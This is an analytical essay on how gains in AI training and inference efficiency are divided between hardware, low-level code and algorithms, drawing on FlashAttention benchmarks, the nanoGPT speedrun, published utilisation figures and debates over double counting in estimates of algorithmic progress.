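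Training with the FP4 circuits also required software changes. Training broke down when every linear layer used FP4, so NVIDIA kept 16% of them in BF16 and left attention in its original precision. In some multiplications, it first mixed the numbers in groups of 16 to spread any outlier over the whole group. It also rounded some numbers at random. For example, 2.25 became 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the errors averaged out. Training got worse when NVIDIA removed any one of these measures.

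*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* focuses on accuracy rather than running time. If the work that can use FP4 takes 60% of the time in an FP8 run, then by Amdahl's law, making that work twice as fast speeds up the whole run by a factor of 1.43, and making it three times as fast speeds up the run by a factor of 1.67.

Research in 2026 has tried to refine the method and extend it to more of the model. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* compares training recipes on medium-sized models but does not establish whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. *FLAMIA* provides four-bit and eight-bit kernels for attention, one of the parts that NVIDIA had kept in formats with more bits.

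### Peak figures credit the chip

Measures of peak throughput count gains from new number formats as hardware progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2023) estimated from limited data that chips were about ten times as fast with 16-bit numbers on Tensor Cores as with 32-bit numbers without them. Pilz and colleagues count this gain on top of the doubling in price-performance every two years. In newer figures from Epoch AI, the average gain is 11-fold for 16-bit numbers and 13-fold for eight-bit integers (INT8). Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance alone grows by 36% a year, so an 11-fold gain equals nearly eight years of progress at that rate.

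The multiples can be even larger for individual chips. Epoch AI lists the H100 as 59 times faster in INT8 than in 32-bit format, but that figure appears to use the "with sparsity" peak. The ordinary peak gives about 30. Most of that speedup comes from the Tensor Cores. The H100's 32-bit peak is 67 TFLOP/s without them, and with them it reaches 495 TFLOP/s in TF32, a slightly shortened format. Going from TF32 to INT8 adds only a factor of four.

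Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has broken down a much larger gain. In a 2023 talk, he said that inference speed (how fast a trained model runs) on a single NVIDIA chip had grown 1,000-fold in a decade (Merritt, *Heeding Huang's Law*). His slides (Hot Chips, *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning*, 2023) show a rise from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the series to the B200, a Blackwell chip, and puts the gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years.

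| Source of the gain | To the H100 | To the B200 | New software needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | Kernels for each format, and methods to keep accuracy |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | Kernels or compilers that use them |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× | Little |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | A model with half its weights set to zero in a regular pattern, and kernels that skip them |
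| Larger chip | None listed | 2× | Little, if there is enough parallel work |

The complex instructions save energy by doing more work per instruction. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction uses 20 times as much energy as a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. When one instruction multiplies two small matrices, this overhead falls to about a fifth of the energy used for the arithmetic. Old code that still uses the simple instructions doesn't get this saving.

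Of the thousandfold gain, only the factor of 2.5 from smaller transistors would have reached old programs more or less automatically. The other factor of 400 needed new software as well as new hardware, since no software could have got 4,000 trillion operations per second out of a K20X. The breakdown also describes peak speeds, so it doesn't show how much faster users' programs became. And it counts a 32-bit operation in 2012, an eight-bit one on the H100 and a four-bit one on the B200 as the same amount of work.

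### Old kernels on new chips

A kernel can run poorly on a new chip even if the format stays the same. The successors to FlashAttention, the attention kernel that avoids storing the full score matrix, show this over three generations of chip. Tri Dao wrote *FlashAttention-2* (2023) for the A100. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues redesigned the kernel for the H100 in *FlashAttention-3* (2024), and Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues redesigned it again for the B200 in *FlashAttention-4* (2026). The table gives the best speed reported for each kernel in a 16-bit format.

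| Kernel | Chip | Best speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 TFLOP/s | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 335 TFLOP/s | About 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 TFLOP/s | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3 | B200 | Does not run | None |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 TFLOP/s | 71% |

The figures for the H100 aren't strictly comparable, because 335 covers the forward and backward passes together, while 740 covers only the forward pass. In direct tests of the forward pass, Shah and colleagues found that FlashAttention-3 was 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the same chip.

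FlashAttention-2 did badly on the H100 partly because it didn't use the chip's new instructions and partly because it did steps in sequence that the chip can do at the same time. A separate unit calculates the exponentials for softmax at 3.9 trillion per second, while the Tensor Cores do 989 trillion operations per second. With a common attention head size, the kernel needs one exponential for every 512 matrix multiplication operations, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. A kernel that did one and then the other could not exceed two-thirds of the Tensor Cores' peak speed. FlashAttention-3 has two groups of threads take turns, so that one calculates exponentials while the other multiplies. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 TFLOP/s to between 620 and 640.

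On the B200, NVIDIA doubled the speed of the Tensor Cores in each multiprocessor but left the exponential unit unchanged. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that, for a typical block of attention, the multiplications and the exponentials now take 1,024 clock cycles each. A kernel that ran them one after the other would reach at most half the peak speed. FlashAttention-4 runs them at the same time and also moves 10–25% of the exponentials to the general-purpose units, which approximate them with a polynomial. The approximation has about 600 times the error of the exponential unit, but the difference almost vanishes after rounding to BF16. NVIDIA has since doubled the speed of the exponential unit on the B300, which should make the approximation less valuable.

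Chips with the same brand name can also need different kernels. *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention kernels written for consumer Blackwell cards cannot fully exploit the data-centre version, which moves data to its Tensor Cores differently. Programmers also keep improving kernels for a given chip after the first good one. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average of 7.3% more throughput than FlashAttention-4 on the B200, although its kernel was 1.5% slower in one of the four kinds of test.

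The best attention speed rose 7.0-fold from FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to FlashAttention-4 on the B200, while the chips' peak 16-bit speed rose 7.2-fold. As in Byrnes's example, anyone who saw only the best kernel on each chip would credit the chips with the whole gain.

The table also gives a real version of the example with the 30-day run. Going from the A100 to the H100 with the old kernel raised the best speed about 1.5-fold, and switching to the new kernel raised it another 2.2-fold. If the kernel change is counted first, it gets no credit, because the new kernel relies on features that the A100 lacks, and the chip gets the full factor of 3.2. *Not All Attention Is Equal* makes a similar point about FlashAttention-3's FP8 mode, whose speed-up is unavailable on the A100 and older chips.

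How much of the speedup to credit to the chip depends on what the figure is for. A company that has to run its existing code next month should value the H100 at 1.5 A100s for this work. Someone forecasting several years ahead can reasonably assume that engineers will write the new kernel, so they can use 3.2 A100s. That assumption has held so far, though FlashAttention-3 came out nearly two years after the H100 went on sale.

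### Models shaped to fit chips

Researchers also design models around the chips' weaknesses, especially slow memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The software stores these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. The chip must read the whole cache for every new token but does little arithmetic on each number, so this work is memory-bound.

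In the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set, and in grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares one. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead stores one short list of numbers per token, from which each head rebuilds its own keys and values. This takes extra arithmetic but greatly reduces the data the chip has to read.

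DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and 128 heads, and each head's keys and values are 128 numbers long. The next table shows the cache that a model of this shape would need in BF16. The last row is the design DeepSeek chose.

| Form of attention | Numbers stored per token in each layer | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each head | 32,768 | 4.0 MB |
| Grouped-query, with eight sets | 2,048 | 250 KB |
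| Multi-query | 256 | 31 KB |
| Multi-head latent | 576 | 70 KB |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's cache of 70 KB per token with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the caches take up 7 GB for DeepSeek-V3 and 52 GB for Llama. At the memory bandwidth of one H100, reading the cache for each new token takes about 2 milliseconds for DeepSeek-V3 and 15 milliseconds for Llama.

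Counting operations misses most of the benefit of these designs, and they would help less on a chip with much faster memory.

The links between chips shaped V3 too. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters: eight of the 256 "experts" in a layer, plus one that all tokens share. According to Zhao and colleagues, training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But V3's experts are on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips, and DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as computation. Its engineers wrote a schedule that overlaps the two, but they still had to set aside 20 of each chip's 132 multiprocessors for communication.

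DeepSeek also restricted the model itself by letting each token use experts on at most four servers. It did this mainly because links within a server were 3.2 times as fast as links between servers. Counting operations means attributing the whole saving to the model's design, even though much of it would have been lost to waiting time without the communication code.

### What is one operation worth?

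The chip time needed for one FLOP therefore depends on its precision. At the same utilisation, an FP8 operation takes half as much chip time as a BF16 one, though each counts as one FLOP. If the team in the opening case moved its whole run from BF16 to FP8 at the same 45% utilisation, the run would take 240,000 chip-hours instead of 480,000, with the same number of operations. If the model then needed 5% more data to reach the same loss because of the lower precision, efficiency measured by operations would fall, even though the run would take only 252,000 chip-hours.

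US export controls on chips adjust for number format. Their metric, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak speed in a format, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in that format. The H100's TPP is 15,824 in both BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,978 × 8), so a chip maker can't change the score just by quoting the peak in another format.

The adjustment works only if halving the bits doubles the speed. The B300 scores 2,250 × 16, or 36,000, in BF16. Its FP4 peak is six times its BF16 peak rather than four times, so it scores 13,500 × 4, or 54,000, in FP4. The rules use the highest score, so the chip counts as 50% more powerful because of a format that many users may not be able to train in.

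TPP can also understate a gain. The H100's score is 3.2 times the A100's, but a team that can switch from BF16 training on A100s to FP8 training on H100s gets 6.3 times the peak throughput. The scores differ by less because TPP counts an FP8 operation as half of a BF16 one, although in DeepSeek's tests it was almost as useful.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is calculated from its peak speed, so no kernel can change it. This makes sense for export controls, since the buyer can improve the code after the chip is exported, as DeepSeek did with its H800s. But using the peak makes TPP a poor guide to how much training a country's chips do.

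Some researchers would drop the single unit and model each kind of chip separately, with its own bottlenecks in design, manufacturing and deployment. Deployment would include kernels, compilers and utilisation. This approach would also suit unusual designs such as Groq's inference chips, which keep their data in memory on the chip, so trends in the bandwidth of separate memory chips don't apply to them.

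With a separate model for each architecture, analysts could record that the H100 was worth 1.5 A100s with one attention kernel and 3.2 with the next. But this approach would be limited by the same shortage of published utilisation figures as a separate category for low-level code, and a regulator could not easily turn a set of such models into a legal threshold. It also wouldn't settle whether a faster kernel is hardware or software progress, because the gain would appear as an improvement in that kind of chip. To compare architectures, analysts would still need a common measure, such as the time each takes to train a model to the same loss, and that time depends on the chip and the code together.

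## How large have the gains been?

People have made AI training much faster on a fixed set of chips within a couple of years. Faster kernels should raise utilisation, yet the utilisation that developers report for their largest training runs has hardly changed. Low-level code accounts for little of the best-documented gain on fixed chips, which explains part of this discrepancy.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

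In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100s to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible, until its loss on a collection of web text falls to 3.28. They can't alter the stream of training text, but they can change almost anything else. The log of records in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) starts at 45 minutes in May 2024. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes. One of the records came from installing a newer version of PyTorch. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds (1.29 minutes), 35 times as fast as the first time in the log.

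How much of this is low-level optimisation depends on what the contestants changed. The training time is:

time = steps × operations per step ÷ operations per second

A step is one update of the model's parameters, made after the model processes a batch of text. Better training methods usually cut the number of steps. In a typical late example from *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), a small addition to the attention layers let the team drop 30 steps and save 0.6 seconds. A leaner model needs fewer operations per step. Low-level optimisation mostly raises the number of operations per second, which on fixed chips means higher utilisation. A related contest counts only steps, so faster kernels don't help. Prime Intellect, an AI company, used AI agents to reach 2,930 steps in that contest, against a human record of 2,990.

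For the first 21 records, up to January 2025, the descriptions in Jordan's log allow a rough split. (The optimiser in the table is the rule that turns the results of the backward pass into changes to the parameters.)

| Main effect | Records | Examples | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps | 2–4, 8, 9, 11, 14, 18 | Better learning rate, a new optimiser called Muon, extra connections between layers | 3.55× |
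| Less time per step | 6, 7, 10 | Sharing out the optimiser's work, newer PyTorch, BF16 for intermediate numbers | 1.33× |
| Both, or unclear | 5, 12, 13, 15–17, 19–21 | A new form of attention, FP8 in the last layer, smaller batches | 3.25× |

The three factors multiply to 15.3, which accounts for the whole fall from 45 minutes to 2.93. The PyTorch upgrade cut the record from 13.1 minutes to 12.0, so the same model trained 9% faster. Record 12 is harder to classify because it combined two changes, and the log doesn't separate their effects. It cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03 with FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates efficient kernels for unusual forms of attention, but it also let the model work with stretches of 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024.

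The amount of training text gives a second check. The baseline trained on 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes, and the early 2025 version trained on 0.73 billion in three minutes. The number of tokens fell 13.7-fold and the training time 15-fold, so each token took only about 9% less time. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, MFU was about 35% for the baseline and 38% for the later version. Both figures are rough because the estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, but utilisation barely changed while training became 15 times as fast.

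The 9% saving is smaller than the table's factor of 1.33 would suggest, because other changes made each step slower. With Muon, the model learns more from each token than with the previous optimiser, but each step takes extra work. Record 6 split that work across the eight chips and cut the time from 15.2 minutes to 13.1. So part of the low-level gain only offset the extra work that a better training method required.

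METR finds that kernel work became more common in later records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), by one of the record holders, roughly estimates the seconds saved by 16 changes. The ten labelled machine learning saved about 19 seconds in total, and the six labelled engineering saved about nine. These labels don't match the formula very well. One "machine learning" change, which saved about four seconds, was to update the model's vocabulary tables only every other step, so the chips exchanged that data half as often and each step took less time. One "engineering" change was a kernel for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). The result is symmetrical, so the kernel calculates half of it and copies the rest, which reduces the number of operations.

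Some of the engineering gains are hard to explain even afterwards. One model had 64 adjustable numbers that set the strength of connections, and it ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72. The author suspects this is due to the way the chips read memory but isn't sure. METR reports another case in which an AI agent discovered that compiled code had been ignoring one of the model's settings, which people had missed for months.

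In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) used AI models to estimate the operations in each record and tried to split the whole speed-up from 2024 to 2026 between fewer operations and everything else. Fewer operations explained nearly all of it, leaving a factor of only about 1.1 for everything else. A 20% error in the operation counts would be larger than that remaining effect, but the estimate agrees with the token figures from Jordan's log.

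The contest's clock also excludes compilation, so it misses some of the time that low-level optimisation takes. Until early 2025, contestants could use a PyTorch setting that tuned kernels for about 25 minutes to save about three seconds of training. The organisers then banned it. On a 30-day run, the same proportional saving would be 12 hours, so a laboratory would have good reason to spend 25 minutes on tuning.

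### How much depends on the starting point

The speedrun's baseline, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, already used fused kernels and FlashAttention, according to Gundlach. This left less room for gains from later low-level work.

The result is different if the count starts with the original GPT-2 of 2019. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training has become 707 times as fast on the same hardware, including gains from BF16 and FlashAttention. The number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that is a factor of 27 to 41, which leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for faster execution. Much of this could come from the number format, since an H100's peak speed in BF16 is about 15 times its peak speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

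Gundlach gets a far smaller remainder, about 2.25, by comparing costs between 2019 and 2024. Training the largest GPT-2 cost up to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy's replication cost $672. In that time, a dollar came to buy about 11 times as many operations at peak speed, and the replication needed about a third as many operations:

$50,000 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 ÷ $672 ≈ 2.25

This method credits shorter number formats to the hardware, as peak figures usually do, whereas Whitfill's total includes them. The result also depends on which peak is used. The factor of 11 uses the H100's FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. If the replication ran in BF16, the correct peak is 989 TFLOP/s, which lowers the hardware gain to about 5.5-fold and doubles the remainder to about 4.5. Gundlach warns that some inputs could be off by a factor of four, so the true remainder could be negligible or fairly large.

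Byrnes's guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also depend on the starting point. For a fixed chip and training setup, he suggests that low-level work might bring a 20-fold gain over an early "slapdash" version, but perhaps a threefold gain over code that already has the easy improvements. One reader doubted even a tenfold gain, because most of a language model's work is large matrix multiplications, which ran fairly efficiently from the start. Neither gives measurements of whole training runs, so their numbers are mainly a reminder to check how efficient the old code was.

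### Benchmarks on the same chips

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, could provide cleaner evidence for larger models. Companies train a specified model to a specified quality and submit their training times. If a company later submits a faster time with the same number of the same chips, the improvement has to come from its software or training settings.

Many MLPerf headlines don't show how much code has improved. Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster* relays figures from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which has an interest in showing that its clusters work well. A training step took 1.2734 seconds on 7,168 GPUs and 1.2712 seconds on 8,192, with the same amount of work per chip. Azure calls this a scaling efficiency of 99.8%. The usual formula, which divides the smaller cluster's time by the larger one's, gives 100.2%, so the difference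 between the two times is probably noise. Azure's code evidently coped with 14% more chips, but the comparison includes no older code, so it can't measure progress over time.

Benchmarks that rerun newer software on the same chips, such as SemiAnalysis's InferenceMAX, measure progress in inference fairly only at the same response speed, because a company can use a chip more efficiently by processing many customers' requests in one batch, which makes each customer wait longer. Other test conditions matter too. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that two measurements of the energy per prompt for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, differed sixfold because the testers made different assumptions and included different equipment.

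### Utilisation in large training runs

If low-level code had improved greatly and nothing else had changed, large training runs should now get much closer to their chips' peak performance. A comment on Byrnes's essay lists five reported figures from 2019 to 2025 and concludes that utilisation varied by less than a factor of two. The commenter says an AI model wrote most of the comment, with many corrections. The table adds two results mentioned earlier, from NVIDIA researchers in 2022 and the Beam model in 2026.

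| Year | Model or system | Chips | Utilisation | What affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | One V100 | 30% | No communication between chips |
| 2022 | PaLM | About 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% | Google's own chips |
| 2022 | NVIDIA's trillion-parameter model | 512 A100s | 56% | A timed test of training steps |
| 2024 | MegaScale | About 12,000 GPUs | 55% | A training system built for very large clusters |
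| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | About 16,000 H100s | 38–43% | A range across different setups |
| 2025 | Llama 4 | About 32,000 H100s | 39% | Measured against the BF16 peak |
| 2026 | Beam | B300s | 21% | Main phase of training only |

The commenter's claim is right for the five original figures, which range from 30% to 55%, a factor of 1.8. It is wrong once the table includes the other two, 21% and 56%, which differ by a factor of 2.7. But the longer list doesn't show an upward trend either, since the highest figures come from 2022 and 2024 and the lowest from 2026.

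The definitions also differ. Google's researchers introduced MFU with PaLM, so the 2019 figure predates the measure and may count operations differently. The comment gives Llama 4's figure as "BF16-equivalent". If the run did its arithmetic in FP8, the same speed would be just under 20% of the peak for that format, about half the reported figure. Developers may also be more willing to publish good figures than bad ones. Utilisation averaged only about 20% in the clusters that Pedersen and colleagues reviewed at NVIDIA.

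The useful work each GPU does can rise greatly even when utilisation stays steady, because peak throughput has risen. At 30% of its peak of 125 TFLOP/s, the V100 did about 38 TFLOP/s. Llama 4's H100s did about 386 TFLOP/s each, roughly ten times as much. The higher peak accounts for a factor of 7.9 and higher utilisation for a factor of 1.3.

### Does steady utilisation hide work?

According to Byrnes's Red Queen argument, engineers must keep improving the code just to hold utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. That would explain these figures. The commenter agrees that most optimisation of large training runs is "treading water" as communication overhead grows.

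Utilisation would probably fall without such work. Memory bandwidth grew more slowly than peak throughput from the A100 to the H100, so a memory-bound kernel that nobody rewrote would lose almost a third of its utilisation. Clusters also grew, which means chips can lose time waiting for one another. Megatron-LM reached its 30% on a single chip, without any such waiting, while Llama 4 reached 39% on about 32,000 chips.

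But larger models also raise utilisation without any work by engineers, because bigger matrices need more operations for every byte the chip moves. These effects cancelling out could explain some of the steadiness. Or laboratories might stop tuning once they reach about 40%, if further tuning costs more than it saves.

METR's later research on the speedrun makes that last possibility less likely. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors and estimates that a 1% improvement takes around 16 hours of work, or about $2,400. The estimate is very uncertain and covers all kinds of improvement. But a 1% improvement is worth $1 million on a $100 million training run, so a laboratory would have reason to stop only if improvements cost it hundreds of times as much as they do in the speedrun.

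The low average in NVIDIA's clusters is evidence that 40% doesn't come automatically with the chips. A team can easily fall short, as in Pedersen and colleagues' case of a forgotten debugging option that cut one run's speed by more than half. This shows that good engineering matters at any given time, but not that it has improved since 2019.

The most direct test is still to run the old code on the new cluster. Suppose a laboratory's utilisation stays at 40% when it moves to the new cluster. If the old code reaches only 20% there, the engineers have doubled the code's speed on that hardware. If the old code reaches 38%, they have added very little.

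The result for single kernels favours Byrnes. On the H100, the best attention speed more than doubled when FlashAttention-3 replaced the kernel written for the A100. A whole training run would gain much less. By Amdahl's law, if attention took 20% of the time, making it 2.2 times as fast would speed up the run by only 12%. So the attention results can't show that utilisation in large runs would have collapsed without new code.

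Laboratories could also publish utilisation week by week as they move to new chips. If it dropped after each move and then recovered over several months, engineers would clearly be restoring lost efficiency. If it were about 40% from the first week, the new chips would seem to need little work, unless the engineers had prepared the code in advance. Running the same code on clusters of different sizes would test the other half of the argument. Azure's result is weak evidence against it, since adding 14% more chips didn't slow the steps, but growing from 1,000 chips to 30,000 is much harder.

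Even these tests would miss some of the benefit. Gundlach argues that techniques such as FlashAttention matter less for cutting costs than for making larger models practical. If a team uses a better kernel to train on longer texts, the benefit appears in what the model can do, and MFU may not change.

Byrnes's account is plausible and probably true of many individual kernels. It is still unknown how much of the steady utilisation it explains, because the comparisons of old and new code cover only parts of a training run.

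### Energy per Gemini prompt

Google has published a rare breakdown of efficiency gains in a widely used service. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by the median text prompt in the Gemini app fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. They attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better machine utilisation.

The factors of 23 and 1.4 multiply to 32.2, which leaves almost nothing for other causes. Neither low-level software nor newer chips have a separate factor, although Elsworth and colleagues list both as likely contributors, along with the XLA compiler, Google's Pallas system for writing kernels, shorter number formats and smaller models. Any gain from compilers and kernels must therefore be included in the 23 or the 1.4.

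The gain from faster kernels is probably included in the factor of 23 for model improvements, because "utilisation" here seems to mean something other than MFU. Google's energy accounts record how long each machine is assigned to a model and how much of that time it is idle. Suppose a machine is assigned for ten hours and works for nine. A kernel that is 1.5 times as fast finishes the same prompts in six hours and leaves the machine idle for four. Each prompt uses less energy, but the share of time the machine is busy falls from 90% to 60% until Google sends it more prompts. In accounts like these, a faster kernel would count as a model improvement and could lower utilisation.

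The factor of 1.4 could instead come largely from distributing prompts better across machines. In May 2025, the AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours per median prompt across all of Google's data centres but 0.10 in the most efficient tenth, which is also a factor of 1.4 within the same month.

The factor of 23 measures a change in the median across Google's models, not in the energy use of a single model. Google ranks its models by energy per prompt and reports the figure for the model that handles the middle prompt. If Google moves many users from a large model to a small one, the median falls even if neither model runs more efficiently than before.

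A count of operations per prompt would narrow this down. If operations had fallen 15-fold, for instance, and utilisation accounted for a factor of 1.4, a factor of about 1.6 would remain for kernels, compilers, number formats and newer chips together. To isolate the effect of the code, Google would have to run the same model on the same chips, under the same load and in the same number format, first with its May 2024 software and then with its May 2025 software.

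## How does the choice of category change measured progress?

Classifying a gain in utilisation as software progress or hardware progress changes the measured rate of each, but not the total, as long as the analyst counts the gain once. If two sources classify the gain differently, multiplying the hardware figure from one by the software figure from the other either counts it twice or omits it.

Suppose a laboratory doubles its spending on training in one year. Chips improve, so a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations at peak speed. New kernels raise utilisation from 30% to 45%, a factor of 1.5. Better methods and data cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third. Effective compute then grows by:

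2 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 3 = 11.7

| Where utilisation goes | Spending | Hardware | Utilisation | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With software | 2× | 1.3× | | 4.5× | 11.7× |
| With hardware | 2× | 1.95× | | 3× | 11.7× |
| In its own category | 2× | 1.3× | 1.5× | 3× | 11.7× |

Software efficiency doubles every 5.5 months in the first row and every 7.6 months in the second. Measured on a log scale, so that the factors' shares add up to 100%, software's share of the same year's growth falls from 61% in the first row to 45% in the second, while hardware's share rises from 11% to 27%.

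The 4.5-fold software rate also can't continue for as long as the threefold rate, because it includes gains in utilisation, which can't exceed 100%. Repeating the 4.5-fold gain would raise utilisation from 45% to 67.5% after one year and to 101% after two. Over five years, a rate of 4.5 gives a gain of about 1,845. If methods and data improved threefold every year and utilisation rose from 30% to 100%, the gain would be 810.

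### Counting utilisation twice, or not at all

There are also two ways to measure the growth in compute. The operations the laboratory performed grew 3.9-fold (2 × 1.3 × 1.5), while the operations its chips could have performed at peak speed grew 2.6-fold (2 × 1.3). Combining these with the two software figures gives four totals:

| Growth in compute | Software 3× (without utilisation) | Software 4.5× (with utilisation) |
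|---|---|---|
| Operations performed, 3.9× | 11.7× | 17.6×, counts utilisation twice |
| Peak capacity, 2.6× | 7.8×, omits utilisation | 11.7× |

All four inputs are correct, but one total is 50% too high and another is a third too low. The first mistake is easy to make with published figures, because most estimates of training compute count the operations performed, which already reflect more efficient use of the chips, and Amodei's compute multipliers include that efficiency too. The second mistake comes from multiplying growth in chip sales by a software rate based on operations, because neither figure includes the efficiency gain.

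In training, the real trend in utilisation seems to be much smaller than the 1.5 in this example. Epoch AI studied models released from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest by training compute at the time. The peak speed of the chips grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. Utilisation grew only about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), based on just 22 models, and would explain about 7% of the growth in compute. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the main analysis because the data were poor and the effect small. At 1.1-fold a year, counting utilisation twice would overstate progress by 10% after one year and about 77% after six.

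Peak figures may omit more when companies run models than when they train them. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with an index of inference performance. It finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while peak eight-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 isn't necessarily due to better code. Inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so chips with faster memory could also increase the capacity to run agents without increasing peak computing capacity.

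### Did Amodei count some gains twice?

Amodei guesses that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, which means it halves about every six months. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists this alongside halving times of eight months from an Epoch AI study and seven and a half months from *The Price of Progress*. The three figures measure different things (training operations, the cost of training and the cost of using models), so their agreement is only weak evidence that any of them is right.

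Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain every year involves double counting. Over seven years, roughly as long as Amodei has worked on language models of the current type, that rate would give a gain of about 16,000-fold. Byrnes uses a more cautious 3,000-fold and still can't find enough separate improvements to explain it. He puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer design, at under tenfold. He doubts that methods for handling long texts could supply a factor of 100, and he thinks low-level optimisations have a ceiling. He also doesn't read Amodei's figure as including better data.

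One of his two examples is the company, described earlier, that has to raise its utilisation from 40% back to 60% after adding chips. The other is about quantisation, which means using a number format with fewer bits. A company buys chips that support such a format, and its staff adapt the code and the training method until the format works. Training costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The staff might call this algorithmic progress, but an outsider would already have recorded the new chips' higher peak speed per dollar as better hardware.

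The error here can be larger than a factor of 1.3. Suppose the new format doubles peak operations per dollar, and the company used to reach 40% of the old peak. If the operations it achieves per dollar rise by a factor of only 1.3, it now reaches 26% of the new peak. Utilisation has fallen to 0.65 times its old level, and 2 times 0.65 is 1.3. An analyst who credits the chips with a factor of 2 and the staff's work with another 1.3 gets 2.6, twice the real gain.

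One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that Amodei was estimating the current rate rather than the average over seven years. Byrnes changed his wording, but said he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when there were more easy discoveries left. The reader answered that many more researchers now work on the problem, perhaps with some help from AI. Another reader had thought it obvious that compute multipliers include better data. The reader who compared utilisation figures from 2019 to 2025 also listed many recent methods that Byrnes's main source had not tested, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gave about a twofold gain. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5 to 10.

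Amodei's essay supports the first reader on the dates. It describes the fourfold fall as a historical trend, but the years it mentions are 2023 and 2024. Two years at that rate give a factor of 16, which is far easier to explain than 3,000. A high rate also isn't by itself a sign of double counting. In his newsletter post for Epoch AI, Ho notes that his own best guess of tenfold a year implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which sounds crazy to him too. His measure counts operations, so kernels can't explain the gain. He suggests better data and methods that work better at larger scale as explanations.

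Amodei also avoids most of the problem in how he uses his figure, because he works in dollars throughout and never multiplies by growth in operations. He compares the cost of DeepSeek-V3 with that of American models from about a year earlier. The trend alone would make a new model three to four times cheaper, and he judges V3 to be about a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, so a cost about eight times lower would be normal. A comparison in dollars should include the effects of cheaper chips, better kernels and coarser formats.

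Multiplying Amodei's 4 by the growth in training operations counts faster chips twice, along with any gain in utilisation. Epoch AI finds that the operations used to train leading models grow about 4.2-fold a year, which would give a total of nearly 17-fold. But chip-hours grow only about 2.6-fold (1.69 × 1.53). If the price of a chip-hour stayed the same, spending would also grow 2.6-fold, and effective compute would grow about 10-fold.

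The effect in Byrnes's first example could distort even a figure in dollars, depending on how Amodei calculated it. If he compared the full cost of reaching the same capability in successive years, the fall in utilisation and the repair would cancel out. If he multiplied the gains from a list of innovations, he would have included the repair but not the loss that made it necessary. Multiplying separate gains can also overstate the total. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several improvements to small language models one at a time. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9.

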